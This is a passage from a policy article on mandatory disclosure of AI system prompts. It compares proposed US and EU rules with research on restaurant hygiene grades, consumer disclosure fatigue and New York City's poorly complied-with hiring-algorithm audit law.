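A separate Senate draft would go beyond disclosure by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws, which could prevent a state from setting a stricter rule on prompts.

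State legislators have mostly pursued a simpler kind of transparency. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, describe the transparency clauses in chatbot bills as requirements to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This notice may help people who might otherwise mistake the AI for a human. It did not reduce persuasion in the British experiment, where almost nobody made that mistake.

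### When mandatory disclosure works

Researchers have studied compulsory disclosure for decades, on subjects from restaurant hygiene to mortgages. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain that for a scheme to succeed, people have to change their choices because of the information, and the organisation disclosing it has to notice those changes and improve. This is most likely to happen when people get the information as they make a decision, in a form they can use quickly.

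Their best-known example is Los Angeles County, which since 1998 has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C by the entrance. Diners can read the grade in a second and choose another restaurant, whose owner will notice the extra trade. An early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined this in 2019 and found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across the region. Even a disclosure with a nearly ideal design may therefore have had less effect than its supporters believed.

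A prompt in an online archive lacks most of a hygiene grade's advantages. Users don't see the prompt when they ask a question, and it takes time to understand. The company can't easily tell whether a user left because of a line in it. The card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was much closer to a hygiene grade.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for people's attention. Someone who used ten AI products, each with a 2,500-word prompt that changed monthly, would have to read 25,000 words a month to keep up, which would take about 100 minutes at an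 ordinary reading speed.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers favour disclosure because it looks cheap, offends few people and lets them respond to a problem without deciding what companies may do. The US order fits this description because it condemns ideological bias but lets a vendor comply with its rule against hidden judgements by disclosing a document.

This argument is weaker when the readers are specialists. Journalists and officials read prompts as part of their jobs and don't need every user to do the same. The EU code avoids relying on inattentive consumers by sending the prompt to the AI Office, but this also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether the office acts on what it reads.

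New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how a disclosure rule can fail before employers publish anything. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the summary reports a ratio of 0.75 for women.

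For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether they use one.

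Enforcement depended largely on complaints, and the city received only two in the law's first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants rarely complain because they seldom know that software rejected them, just as the furniture shop's customers don't know that the assistant is instructed to leave out other shops.

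The rules on system prompts leave similar choices to the organisations they are meant to bind. A US agency that wants to buy a model quickly can decide not to ask for the prompt. An EU signatory is the first to judge whether an edit is serious enough to report, and officials cannot question that judgement if they never learn of the edit.
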